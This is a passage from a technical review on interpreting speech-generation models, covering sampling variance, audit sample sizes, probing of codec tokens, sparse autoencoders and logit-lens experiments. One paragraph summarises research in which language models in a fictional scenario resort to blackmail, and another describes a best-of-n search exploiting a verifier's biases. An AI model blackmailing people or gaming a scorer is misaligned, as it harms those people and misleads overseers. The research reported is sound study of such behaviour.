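For "You're leaving", such a model can give a 50 per cent probability to a token that starts a fall in pitch and 50 per cent to one that starts a rise. It picks one at random, and the later tokens depend on that pick, so the result can be either a proper statement or a proper question.

How much the prosody varies depends heavily on the model. Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*, had seven systems speak the same texts in the same voices with five different random seeds. Twenty listeners rated how much the prosody differed within each set, and the team developed an automatic measure that correlated with the ratings at 0.77. On one collection of audiobook sentences, the three systems that generate tokens in sequence scored between 121 and 134 on this measure. Three flow-matching systems,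 whose output also varies because they start from random noise, scored between 80 and 115. Training CosyVoice 2 on preferences between outputs cut its score by 18.8 per cent. Because the texts were the same, these differences come from how engineers built and tuned the systems.

The models also don't reproduce the full variety of human speech. *Beyond Controllability* (2026) measured how many different-sounding speakers systems produce from written descriptions of a voice. In three systems, the researchers varied either the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, or how strongly the description guides the output. Even at the settings that produced the most variety, none of the three matched the variety of real speech. H(speech | text) for people is therefore a poor estimate of how random a particular model's output is.

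Developers can also use the randomness by generating many candidates and keeping the one that a scorer, or "verifier", rates highest. Ye and colleagues tested this and a more elaborate search that keeps 16 partial recordings, extends each by half a second in 16 different ways, and retains the best 16 of the resulting 256. With a verifier for emotion, the similarity between the emotion of Llasa's English speech and that of a reference speaker rose from 0.768 to 0.937, close to the 0.94 that real recordings achieved. In Chinese it rose from 0.836 to 0.974, which is higher than real recordings achieved. This suggests that the search partly exploits the verifier's quirks, and the team describes the outputs as moving towards the verifier's biases.

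The search left Llasa's weights unchanged. If a product worked this way, the speech generator's hidden states could show how a mournful rendering became likely enough to be sampled, but not why the customer heard that one instead of the 255 others. The reason would be in the verifier, so an auditor who examined only the generator would miss it.

### Separating tendency from chance

An auditor usually wants to know what a model tends to do, not what it did once. The law of total variance separates the two. Let A be an attribute of a reply, such as its average pitch, and let C be the conditions under which the model produced it, such as the prompt and the chosen voice. Then

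Var(A) = Var(E[A | C]) + E[Var(A | C)].

The first term measures how much the average varies across conditions, and the second measures how much replies vary under the same conditions. Suppose an assistant's pitch averages 220 Hz after a cheerful prompt and 180 Hz after a sombre one, with a standard deviation of 20 Hz in each case, and the two prompts are equally common. Each average is 20 Hz from the overall mean, so the first term is 20² = 400. The second term is also 20² = 400, so the prompt accounts for half of the variance and chance for the other half.

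A measurement that ignores this split is hard to interpret. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) calculated the spread of pitch and speaking rate for each text by pooling all speakers and all repeated samples. A large pooled spread may mean that the speakers differ from one another or that each speaker varies a lot between samples.

The chance term also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. A speech-to-speech model samples both the words and the sound of its reply, and different words call for different pitch. Fixing the reply's text removes that part of the variance from the chance term. Generation settings also affect the term. *LJ-Spoof*, a 2026 collection of synthetic speech, varied noise seeds, the number of noise-removal steps, temperature and other controls in its TTS systems. In *A Unified Neural Codec Language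 Model for Selective Editable Text to Speech* (2026), a requested change in speaking speed went in the right direction more than 92.5 per cent of the time when each draw was limited to the most probable tokens making up half the total probability. Raising the limit to 80 per cent of the probability reduced this to 75 per cent, so an audit at one setting may not hold at another.

Retraining adds a further source of variation. *GSLM2* (2026) trained eight copies of a speech encoder from different random starts and subtracted the variance due to later stages to estimate how much the encoder alone contributed. The researchers concluded that leaving out encoder retraining would understate the uncertainty. Auditors run a similar risk if they assume that results for one version of a voice model carry over to the next.

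### What it costs to measure a tendency

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a voice assistant imitates a real person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. If the true rate is p, the probability of hearing no imitations in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this drops below 5 per cent at n = 2,995, so after about 3,000 replies with no imitations, the auditor can rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95 per cent confidence. If one reply is an imitation, the auditor needs about 4,740 replies in total to make the same claim.

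Listening to 3,000 ten-second replies takes more than eight hours. A scorer would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 clean replies, someone would have to check about three false alarms. The choice of prompts also matters. Three thousand replies to one prompt don't show how the assistant responds to other prompts, while one reply to each of 3,000 prompts gives an average that could hide a single prompt that the assistant answers with an imitation every time.

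A token model assigns a probability to every token, so in principle an auditor could add up the probabilities of all the replies that imitate someone instead of sampling. But Mimi uses 1,100 bits for a second of audio, which allows 2^1100 different sequences, far too many to list.

Detecting a small shift in an average also takes many samples. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a standard approximation is n ≈ 16σ²/δ² samples per condition, where σ is the standard deviation. A developer might suspect that an assistant lowers its pitch by 5 Hz when a caller sounds sad. If the pitch of individual replies has a standard deviation of 20 Hz, testing this would take about 16 × 400 / 25 = 256 replies to sad callers and 256 to others. If keeping the words of the reply the same cut the standard deviation to 10 Hz, 64 of each would be enough.

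Research on speech generation typically uses far fewer samples per prompt. Yang, Han and colleagues used five seeds, and Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) drew five continuations in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*. These numbers suit studies that average over many prompts, but for a single prompt, five clean samples rule out only rates above 45 per cent.

### Text models sample too

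Random sampling and many valid outputs do not by themselves explain why speech generators are hard to interpret, because text models have both. A chatbot also draws its tokens at random, and a request for advice has many acceptable answers, yet researchers have explained more about text models than about speech generators.

Researchers have had to adapt their methods to random sampling. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single sample of a model's written reasoning is not enough to work out what caused its decision. They studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. For each sentence of the reasoning, they had the model generate the rest 100 times from that point and compared how often it ended in blackmail with and without the sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, although someone reading a single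 transcript might well have taken them for the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

The same procedure would work on a voice. A researcher could keep the first second of a warm reply, generate the remainder 100 times, and repeat this from later and later frames to find where warmth becomes likely. A four-second reply from Moshi has 50 frames, so resampling from every frame would take 5,000 continuations. Generating these is feasible, but judging them is harder. Macar and colleagues used a language model to label each written response, but when Yang, Han and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge differences in prosody, its answers correlated with those of human listeners at only 0.27.

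The problem may still be greater for speech than for text. Chou and colleagues point out that speech models have to represent acoustic, speaker and timing variation that text models can ignore. Moshi also samples far more audio tokens than text tokens, so its audio can vary by chance at many more points, although many of those samples probably make no audible difference. But the comparison makes text look slightly easier to explain than it is. Researchers would also find it hard to say why a chatbot's written reply was warm in tone, which is the closer parallel to a warm voice.

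### Replaying a reply

Researchers can recover what the network computed even when its output is sampled randomly. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which concerns text models, writes a response as z = f(x, ε), where x is the prompt and ε is the random seed, so fixing both fixes the response. A researcher who has saved the tokens doesn't need the seed, because feeding the prompt and tokens back through the model reproduces the hidden states and probabilities at every step, apart from tiny rounding differences. Koriagin and colleagues used this kind of replay when they analysed CosyVoice3 with sparse autoencoders.

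Suppose the replay shows a 30 per cent probability for the token that began a warm, falling pitch and 25 per cent for a brisker alternative. The network computed both probabilities, and a researcher can trace that computation with the usual tools; only the draw was random. From the next step onwards, the chosen token is part of the input, so the model may continue warmly because it started warmly. This is an ordinary cause inside the model, and the replay preserves it.

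Replay requires access to more than the audio. An outsider with only the audio would have to convert it back into tokens, which may differ from the ones the model drew. In a system with a flow-matching decoder, the developer would also have to save the random noise from which the decoder started. These are record-keeping problems that a developer could solve by logging a little more.

Sampling therefore explains the effort needed to measure a tendency, such as how often an assistant imitates someone or whether it speaks differently to sad callers. It doesn't explain well why a single reply is hard to trace. Having many valid renderings makes a choice harder to explain, because none is the only correct one. Neither argument implies that the internal features behind a voice should be hard to find or name. FastSpeech 2, for example, faces the one-to-many problem and still has a pitch setting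 that people can read.

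## Probing studies of codec tokens

FastSpeech 2 predicts pitch as a number that anyone can read. A model that generates codec tokens instead predicts something like "entry 1047 of codebook 0". People often describe such tokens as not human-readable, which is true in the sense that a person can't tell what entry 1047 sounds like by looking at it. But researchers have used trained classifiers to recover speech sounds, gender, accent and some intonation from codec tokens, much as they do with the hidden states of speech recognisers, which nobody can read by eye either.

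### What entry 1047 stands for

Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, tried to match single tokens to sounds. They used TIMIT, a set of recordings of Americans reading sentences aloud, and a recogniser that names the most likely speech sound every 20 milliseconds, which gave each of Mimi's 80-millisecond frames four labels. All four agreed in 64 per cent of 52,749 frames, and the other frames covered at least two different sounds. The team tentatively matched entry 1047 to "mðə", the end of "from" followed by "the", based on a single frame.

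Of Mimi's eight codebooks, numbered 0 to 7, codebook 0 was trained to imitate WavLM. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, examined codebook 0 using recordings of 58 people reading one TIMIT sentence and 55 reading another. On average, a token went with its most common phoneme 89 per cent of the time, but a phoneme's most common token accounted for only 39 per cent of the phoneme's occurrences. The variety of tokens for a phoneme was equivalent to about six equally common ones.

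A dictionary could list six tokens for one phoneme, but the tokens for a phoneme changed with the sentence. For 14 of the 15 phonemes that occur in both sentences, the tokens differed by more than chance would explain. For several, including "s" and "g", the two sentences shared almost no tokens. The 89 per cent figure therefore looks too high. The team calculated it within each sentence, where a token that stands for the "s" of one particular word would be counted as a general "s" token because it has few other places to occur.

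*Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested several widely used speech tokenisers on individual words and found mainly phonetic structure. This supports the warning from Mousavi and colleagues about the name "semantic".

### Reading the whole sequence

In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok and colleagues looked for pitch in both single tokens and whole sequences. They studied SpeechTokenizer, which has eight codebooks and trains the first to imitate HuBERT, and BigCodec, which has one large codebook. For the tokens that occur with one class of vowel, they plotted the codewords so that similar ones lay close together. Apart from one small cluster of high-pitched tokens, the plots showed no pattern in pitch. The pitch at which a given token occurred also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 40 Hz.

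They then trained a transformer network to predict pitch and content from the complete token sequence. Compared with a similar network given a spectrogram, its average pitch error was 41 per cent larger with SpeechTokenizer's tokens and 53 per cent larger with BigCodec's. To predict content, the network had to choose among 100 classes of speech sound, and its accuracy was 82 per cent with SpeechTokenizer and 74 per cent with BigCodec, compared with 81 per cent for the spectrogram. Pitch that seemed absent from individual tokens was mostly recoverable from the sequence. This shows that the tokens carry pitch, but because the transformer is itself opaque, it doesn't give a person any rule for reading pitch from them.

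The same plots can mislead about speakers. They barely showed speaker identity in SpeechTokenizer's first codebook. In *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) trained a speech generator that received only the tokens of that codebook. A classifier could tell the original speaker's gender from the generated speech 92.7 per cent of the time, and that information must have come from the tokens. The result for identity was less clear, but a verification system, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person, had an error rate of 28.8 per cent on the output, where chance would be 50 per cent.

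### One sentence in 1,029 versions

Ballier and colleagues report the least encouraging result for reading prosody. They used software to make 1,029 versions of the sentence "He arrived on time", changing only the last syllable. They varied its pitch from 100 to 490 Hz in steps of 10 Hz, its duration from 10 to 390 milliseconds in steps of 10, and its glissando, a glide in pitch within the syllable. They encoded every version with Mimi, then tried to predict each value from the last syllable's tokens, using the five other versions whose tokens matched best. In a separate test on TIMIT, they predicted the speech sound in each frame from its eight tokens.

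| What the classifier predicted | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Duration | 92.3% |
| Speech sound (TIMIT) | 68.3% |
| Pitch | 15.5% |
| Glissando | 8.1% |

Guessing among the 40 possible pitch values would be right about 2.5 per cent of the time, so the pitch score is better than it looks. The score also treated near misses as complete failures. A classifier whose guesses were spread evenly over the seven values within 30 Hz of the true pitch would be exactly right one time in seven, or 14 per cent, although its average error would be only 17 Hz. A classifier that was usually wrong by 200 Hz could get the same score. Reporting the average error in hertz would have distinguished the two.

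The classifier also treated each token as a separate label, so two tokens counted as completely different even if their codewords were almost identical. Neighbouring pitches may produce neighbouring codewords, but the classifier could not use that similarity. The 15.5 per cent is therefore weak evidence that Mimi's tokens lack pitch, and better evidence that token numbers are a poor way to look for it.

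The duration score has the opposite problem. Ballier and colleagues point out that a longer syllable takes up more frames, so the classifier may have done little more than count tokens. Counting can't fully explain the score if the classifier had to distinguish durations 10 milliseconds apart, because each frame lasts 80 milliseconds. But all the versions use the same sentence, so where the syllable ends within its last frame could leave a consistent trace in the tokens. Neither cue would show that Mimi represents rhythm in a way that carries over to other sentences.

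In *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) tested whether codecs capture differences among nuclear tunes, a question closer to what listeners care about. A nuclear tune is the pitch movement at the end of a phrase, such as the rise that can turn "Her name is Marilyn" into a question. They used 4,656 recordings of eight tunes, nearly all by 30 speakers imitating a model. Instead of the token numbers, they used the codewords, which are vectors, averaged over the final word.

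Vigneaux and Cole's best linear probes chose the right tune from eight options 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 12.5 per cent by guessing. For the five groups of tunes that people reliably tell apart, accuracy was 45 per cent. For two-way distinctions it was 74 to 89 per cent, and highest for a high rise against a low fall. These top scores come from Mimi's vectors before quantisation, but probes on codewords from codebooks 0, 1 and 2 also clearly beat guessing on every task. More flexible probes did better on the five groups but still fell far short of human listeners, which they take as a sign of a basic limitation in current codecs. Mimi appears to preserve the difference between a rise and a fall but blur some finer distinctions.

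Pitch can sometimes be read easily from codec representations. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on representations from two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and from a continuous audio compressor. A linear probe on the resulting features chose the right pitch out of 66 semitone classes 75 to 87 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower for loudness, at 56 to 63 per cent for EnCodec and less for the others, and never exceeded 46 per cent for timbre. The recordings were of singing and instruments, which hold steady notes, so accuracy would probably be lower for speech. Still, a result this high makes it unlikely that compression into codes always hides pitch.

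### Why a token dictionary fails

Residual quantisation explains how a single token can be almost meaningless while the full set is informative. Suppose a codec stored only pitch, with entries of 100 and 200 Hz in its first codebook and −20 and +20 Hz in its second. The four combinations give 80, 120, 180 and 220 Hz. The +20 entry occurs at 120 and 220 Hz, which average 170 Hz, and the −20 entry occurs at 80 and 180 Hz, which average 130 Hz. A dictionary that defined each entry by its average pitch would therefore list pitches the codec never produces, even though adding the two entries for a frame gives its pitch exactly.

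A probe trained on the summed codewords can use this, but a dictionary of single tokens can't. A dictionary of combinations would avoid the problem in the toy codec, which has only four. Mimi has 2^88 possible combinations per frame, so almost none of them would ever appear in a collection of recordings. Context is another difficulty because Mimi's encoder uses up to 20 seconds of sound to choose the tokens for one frame.

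Replacing tokens gives some evidence of how widely Mimi spreads information. Saloev and colleagues changed a single token in codebook 0 and found no effect on a speech recogniser's word error rate. Setting the whole codebook to one constant entry raised the rate from 49.3 to 70.1 per cent, though the codec itself had already raised it from 19.4 per cent on the original recordings. They used only eight sentences from one speaker. In an informal test, Ballier and colleagues filled codebook 0 with arbitrary numbers and heard little difference. When they altered several codebooks together, the words became unintelligible.

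Saloev and colleagues also measured how much knowing a token reduces uncertainty about the phoneme. The reduction was 84 per cent for codebook 0 and 56 to 67 per cent for each of the other seven. Small samples account for some of this. Shuffled tokens from codebook 0 scored 22 to 29 per cent, and a codebook that uses more distinct entries would score higher by chance. Even so, both kinds of test suggest that phonetic information isn't confined to the codebook designed for it.

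### Where speaker traits appear

Researchers often describe the order of the codebooks as a progression. *AURA* (2026), summarising earlier work, says that early codebooks mainly capture content and deeper ones add finer detail such as speaker characteristics. Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 17 codecs in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*. They rebuilt recordings from the first codebook alone, then from the first two, and so on, and had automatic classifiers judge each version. For each trait, they recorded how many codebooks were needed for the classifiers' chance-corrected agreement with their verdicts on the original recordings to reach 90 per cent of its final level.

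Identifying the speaker's sex took the fewest codebooks. Voice quality (such as whether a voice is husky or nasal) and age group took the most, and emotion and accent fell in between. Results also varied within a trait. Laughter was recognisable about 20 per cent of the way through the codebooks (the second or third of eight), but coughs and sneezes only at 50 to 60 per cent. Anger and sadness were recognisable earlier than disgust or fear.

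No single order of codebooks fits every trait, and an auditor can't assume that there is one "emotion codebook". The exact ranking is less certain, because the emotion test used 600 clips from ten speakers and a classifier may give the same label to a degraded recording that would sound quite different to a person.

It is fairly clear where Mimi encodes gender. Ballier and colleagues counted the tokens in each codebook that appeared only in men's speech or only in women's speech in TIMIT.

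| Codebook | Distinct tokens used | Used by one gender only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,821 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 858 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 1,641 | 22.1% |
| 3 | 1,857 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 1,919 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1,916 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 1,933 | 7.5% |
| 7 | 1,943 | 5.7% |

A token that occurs only once can appear with only one gender, so rare tokens inflate these shares. But rarity is unlikely to explain the peak at codebook 1. Every codebook supplies one token per frame, and codebook 1 has the fewest distinct tokens, so each of its tokens occurs more often on average than those in other codebooks.

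An informal test of another codec gave a similar result. For the forum post *Interpy experiments on Qwen3-TTS*, David Africa encoded five clips from each of ten speakers with the Qwen3-TTS tokeniser, which has 16 codebooks. A classifier identified the speaker about 10 per cent of the time from codebook 0, which is chance, and about 30 per cent from codebook 1. When he swapped codebooks 1 and 2 between speakers, the speaker embedding, a vector that summarises how a voice sounds, moved about 80 per cent of the way to the other speaker. Swapping codebook 0 mainly changed the words. The experiment is small and unreviewed, and 30 per cent of 50 clips is only 15. The swap is still the more interesting result, because it changed the sound instead of just predicting a label.

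### Sparse autoencoders on codec representations

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang and colleagues averaged each recording's codec vectors over time and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. They then trained two classifiers to separate North American from British speakers, one on the autoencoder's features and the other on each recording's original vector. They measured accuracy with an F1 score that weights both accents equally and runs from 0 to 100.

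On the original vectors, SpeechTokenizer scored 92 and Mimi 89, while EnCodec and another codec, DAC, scored about 80. Keeping only a few active features lowered the scores of DAC and SpeechTokenizer by roughly 3 to 9 points, but lowered the score of one version of EnCodec by 16 to 20. The loss was smaller when EnCodec ran at a low bitrate with fewer codebooks, which fits the idea that spreading information over many codebooks makes it harder to separate into features. This may also help explain why *AudioSAE* had trouble with EnCodec. Most of the accent information in Mimi and SpeechTokenizer lay in which features were active, while in DAC and EnCodec it lay more in how strongly they were active.

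Wang and colleagues describe a small loss as "interpretability", which somewhat overstates the result. The small loss shows that a classifier can detect accent from the sparse features, but the researchers could get this result without naming any feature or listening to what it does.

In a second paper with the same main title, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, the team found the 30 features that were active more often for one group of speakers than for another, changed them in recordings, and decoded the result into sound. They tested five codecs, including Mimi and the Qwen3-TTS tokeniser, and used automatic classifiers to predict the speaker's gender, age and accent from the decoded audio.

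Steering worked best for gender. In all five codecs, it could turn a female voice into one that the classifier labeled male, and in three of them, including Mimi, it worked almost as well in reverse. Making older speakers sound younger also worked in every codec, but making younger speakers sound older was unreliable, and with EnCodec it failed. Shifts from a South Asian to an American accent were more consistent than the reverse. Stronger steering didn't always work better. Changing 30 random features in Mimi affected gender much less than changing the chosen features, so the chosen features seem to matter.

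The steering usually made the words harder to recognise and lowered the predicted sound quality, which suggests that the features mix speaker traits with other information. The experiment altered recordings of human speech rather than tokens generated by a language model, so it can't show why a speech generator would produce one voice rather than another. Answering that requires changing features inside the generating network.

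### Codecs that keep attributes apart

Engineers can also design codecs that encode different aspects of speech in separate parts, some of which can be checked by ear. *SAC* (2025) describes a codec with one stream for content and one for acoustic detail. Decoding the content stream alone kept the words, with a word error rate of 4 per cent, but lost the speaker's pitch and resonances, while the acoustic stream alone kept pitch and resonances but sounded like noise. *DisCo-Speech* (2025) separates content, prosody and timbre, and its prosody part alone produces the rhythm and intensity of a sentence without intelligible words. A listener could use such a part to judge a reply's delivery without being influenced by its wording.

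Torres and colleagues measured the drawbacks of separating speech content from speaker identity by training the same kind of generator on many representations. When a network learned to transcribe speech through a codebook of 256 entries, its tokens contained almost no information about the speaker. A gender classifier was right 53.0 per cent of the time, while always answering "female" would have scored 52.9. The classifier was right 99.2 per cent of the time when a codebook of the same size learned only to reconstruct its input, and 99.0 per cent when the network learned to transcribe without the small codebook. Hiding the speaker's gender therefore required both the text training and the small codebook.

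The transcription codebook mostly degraded intonation. The correlation between the pitch curves of the original and generated speech was 0.87 with the reconstruction codebook and 0.33 with the transcription codebook, while word errors rose from 1.1 to 2.7 per cent. The sentence still needs some intonation, so the generator supplies its own. In a deployed system, the decoder would therefore determine part of the prosody, much as it probably determines the voice in MOSS-Speech.

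*ProsoCodec* (2026), which presents a codec for changing the voice in a recording while keeping its prosody, found that raising the tokens' bitrate improved reconstruction but let the original speaker's timbre leak through. The paper settled on 150 bits per second, about a seventh of Mimi's rate.

Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Kanade* that earlier codecs designed to separate content from speaker information often leak speaker information into their content tokens. Their codec uses a single stream of tokens for what changes during an utterance and one vector for what stays constant, such as the speaker's identity and the microphone. At 25 tokens a second, speech rebuilt by Kanade has a word error rate of 2.4 per cent, compared with 1.9 for the original recordings. Its pitch correlation is 0.88, while the best codecs with several codebooks reach about 0.95.

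In a voice assistant built this way, the language model would choose the content tokens and the developer would supply the constant vector. If the separation held, an auditor worried about impersonation could compare that vector with the voices of real people. The separation would be much less useful to an auditor worried about emotional manipulation, because prosody would remain in the content tokens, mixed with the sounds of the words.

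## Logit-lens experiments on speech models

Codec tokens record what a speech generator has already chosen. The hidden states that lead up to a token can show the choice while it forms, and the logit lens is the simplest way to read them. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 for the text model GPT. It takes a hidden state h from any layer and computes

softmax(W · Norm(h)).

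W is the model's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. Norm rescales h as the model rescales its last hidden state. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* explains that this gives h the scale and distribution that the output layer normally receives. Multiplying by W gives every entry a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's prediction. It can work on earlier layers because each layer adds its result to a running total, so an intermediate state already contains part of the final one.

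The formula works with any vocabulary, but a person can interpret the result only if the entries mean something on their own. Suppose a rescaled state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three entries: "ocean" with the row (1, 1), "notion" with (1, 0) and "motion" with (0, 1). The scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so a researcher can see that "ocean" is the most probable word. If the same rows belonged to entries 1047, 212 and 1630 of a codebook, the probabilities would be the same, but the researcher would learn only that entry 1047 is the most probable.

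### Naming what the model hears

The logit lens can read a voice attribute when the model's answer is a word, because the vocabulary has an entry for that word. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied three models that take in audio and answer in text. They used 500 recordings for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender and emotion, the language, and the animal making a sound. Each prompt ended with a phrase such as "The speaker's gender is", and they applied the lens at "is", where the next word should be the answer. For every layer, they counted how often the correct label had a higher probability than the other possible labels.

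Gender generally became readable in earlier layers than emotion. The models' final answers were right 67 to 86 per cent of the time for gender, which had two options, and 34 to 64 per cent for emotion, which had five. When a model answered wrongly, the correct label had often scored higher in the middle layers than in later ones. This fits Peng and Nuchged's finding that models encode emotions that don't appear in their answers.

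The team also blocked the final position from attending to the audio. Accuracy fell noticeably in most cases, so the models seem to retrieve the attribute from the recording when they have to name it. This supports the idea that a question about emotion causes a model to collect emotional cues, which would explain why probes at different positions gave such different results.

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the lens earlier, at the positions where Qwen3-Omni's Thinker receives the sound. They kept a multiple-choice question fixed and changed only the recording. In the middle layers, the correct option ranked highest 40.0 per cent of the time with the real clip, 32.2 per cent with a different clip of the same category and 21.8 per cent with silence. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The different clip is a fairer comparison than silence, which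 produces fewer audio positions and so fewer chances of a high rank. The 7.8-point difference between the two clips is modest but comes from the sound.

They also checked whether the Thinker uses this information. They took ten clips it had answered correctly, blanked out the audio, and copied in hidden states from the original run. Copying states at the audio positions in the middle layers restored nine of the ten answers, while copying them in the last fifth of the layers restored none.

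Some of the words decoded with the lens described the manner of speaking. For a sarcastic clip, they included "frustration", which appeared in neither the prompt nor a written caption of the clip. The team compared the Thinker's internal states when it was given audio clips with its states when it was given only their captions. Of 39 emotional states readable from the audio, 33 were missing with the captions alone. The comparison used clips for which the audio and the caption led to different answers, so the figure probably overstates the usual difference.

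Fan and colleagues used the ordinary logit lens, which they describe as a less computationally demanding substitute for the Jacobian lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced for language models in 2026. They consider the Jacobian lens more faithful and recommend a larger study with a lens of that kind. Applying a more faithful lens to the Thinker would still not show how the Talker chooses the codec tokens.

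### Text inside models that produce speech

Text also shows up under the lens in models whose output is speech. An interleaved model learns from sequences that switch between text and speech tokens mid-sentence. Each word appears in only one form, so the model never learns to transcribe, but its vocabulary contains both kinds of token. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) played speech to several such models and added up the probability that each layer gave to text tokens and to speech tokens.

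In a model built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, speech tokens dominated layers 0 to 2, text tokens dominated from layer 2 to layer 25, and speech tokens dominated again in layers 26 to 28. The pattern was the same when the team counted only the 200 most probable tokens, which makes it less likely that text dominated merely because its vocabulary is much larger. The pattern also fits the tentative evidence from MOSS-Speech, whose hidden states for speech and text diverged again in the last few layers.

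For about 62 per cent of spoken words, the correct word was among the ten most probable tokens at some point. This is a generous test, because a typical word spans six speech tokens and a success at any of them, in any layer, counted. At the last speech token of each word, the figure was 34 per cent. Other words of similar frequency scored much lower under the same rule, so the rule doesn't explain the result. The lens also made some words readable before anyone had said them, such as "London" during the prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is".

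The result depends heavily on how the model learned. All the models in the table have the same Llama architecture.

| Starting point and further training | Spoken word in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Text model, then one-third interleaved data (published model) | 61.9% |
| Text model, then one-third interleaved data (retrained by Sternberg and colleagues) | 48.8% |
| Text model, then two-thirds interleaved data | 49.1% |
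| Text model, then five-sixths interleaved data | 2.7% |
| Text model, then speech and text without interleaving | 3.8% |
| Text model, then speech only | 0.16% |
| Random start, then one-third interleaved data | 2.2% |

The 0.16 per cent shows that the lens finds almost no words in a model whose further training was on speech alone, but the model may still keep track of them. When every correct answer in training is a speech token, training lowers the probability of every text token, and the lens may then miss information that is still there. Sternberg and colleagues used only the logit lens for this comparison, but they tried other methods on an interleaved model built on Qwen2.5. In that model, the lens found the spoken word 33 per cent of the time and a trained linear probe found it 87 per cent of the time, so the lens can evidently miss most of the words that the hidden states contain.

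The team took the hidden states from speech they gave to the models, mostly synthetic prompts and, as a check, 2,100 natural utterances, rather than from replies the models composed. But an interleaved model predicts the next speech token at every position, so the last layers were preparing speech output even while the model processed input. These models use only 500 speech units, derived from phonetic features like those of HuBERT, and a separate decoder turns the units into sound. Much of the voice must therefore come from that decoder, and Sternberg and colleagues leave the models' acoustic abilities to future work.

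Even when the logit lens shows readable text, a model may handle speech differently from writing. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), Modica, Landin and colleagues studied SpiritLM, another interleaved model, with prompts such as "The capital of Italy is". They added noise to the subject of the prompt, then restored parts of the network's computation one at a time to see which brought back the correct written answer. With typed prompts, the effective restorations clustered around the subject, but with spoken prompts the effects were much weaker and more spread out. The team can't tell how much of this difference comes from errors in matching speech tokens to words.

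### Listening and speaking at once

A full-duplex model such as Moshi listens while it speaks, so researchers can compare the two activities in one network. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison mainly in PersonaPlex, another full-duplex model. While a synthetic user asked about the pros and cons of renewable energy, PersonaPlex stayed silent and its text output was mostly padding, but its middle layers favoured words the user might say next. After "their", the candidates included "own" and "pro", and the user's next word was "pros". When PersonaPlex spoke, the same layers favoured its own words.

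The team turned this into two scores. The listening score is the probability a hidden state assigns to the user's next audio token. The speaking score is the average probability it assigns to the text and audio tokens the model is producing. In ordinary turn-taking, the listening score was high while the user talked, then dropped quickly as the speaking score rose. But when the user interrupted, the listening score took seven or eight time steps, or about 0.6 seconds, to recover.

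To shorten the lag, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state during speaking from the average during listening. They steered the model by adding this difference to its hidden states for three steps at the start of each interruption. The test used 100 questions that make sense only if the model catches the first word, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex answered 28 per cent correctly when interrupted, 45 per cent when interrupted and steered, and 49 per cent when not interrupted. Steering also raised the share of replies that mentioned the first word from 40 to 72 per cent.

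The difference that the lens revealed therefore affects what the model hears. The 45 per cent is probably a little high, because the team tried various layers and steering strengths on the same questions and reported the best setting. In a third model, Raon-SpeechChat, steering raised correct answers from 3 to 17 per cent, above its 10 per cent without any interruption. With 100 questions, the gain beyond 10 per cent could be chance, but steering may also do more than remove the delay.

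This experiment shows that the logit lens can be useful even when codec tokens have no names. Chang and colleagues knew which token the user's speech would produce next, so they could look up its probability without knowing what it sounded like. They did this only for the first codebook, because it mainly carries the content of speech and the timing of later codebooks differs between models. They also scored PersonaPlex's answers from transcripts, so the results don't show whether steering changed its voice. They describe the scores as approximations that can be noisy for a single example.

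### Why the voice stays out of view

None of these experiments reads the voice or tone in which a model is about to speak. In *AudioLens*, gender and emotion were readable because the model was prompted to name them, whereas a speech generator can sound warm without producing the word "warm".

Codec tokens make logit-lens results hard to read because they have no names and because several tokens can represent the same phoneme. Saloev and colleagues found that the tokens for one phoneme were as varied as six equally common tokens. If a hidden state strongly indicated an "s" but split the probability evenly among six tokens, each would get only about 17 per cent, and the prediction would look uncertain. A researcher could add up the probabilities of a labelled group of tokens, such as those that occur mainly in women's speech, but a group that works for one sentence might fail for the next,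 because the tokens that Saloev and colleagues studied often changed between sentences.

Later codebooks are harder to reach. Moshi's small network draws its eight audio tokens, a₁ to a₈, in sequence from the context vector z. Once the text token is fixed, the probability of the second audio token given z alone is

P(a₂ | z) = Σ P(a₂ | z, a₁) P(a₁ | z),

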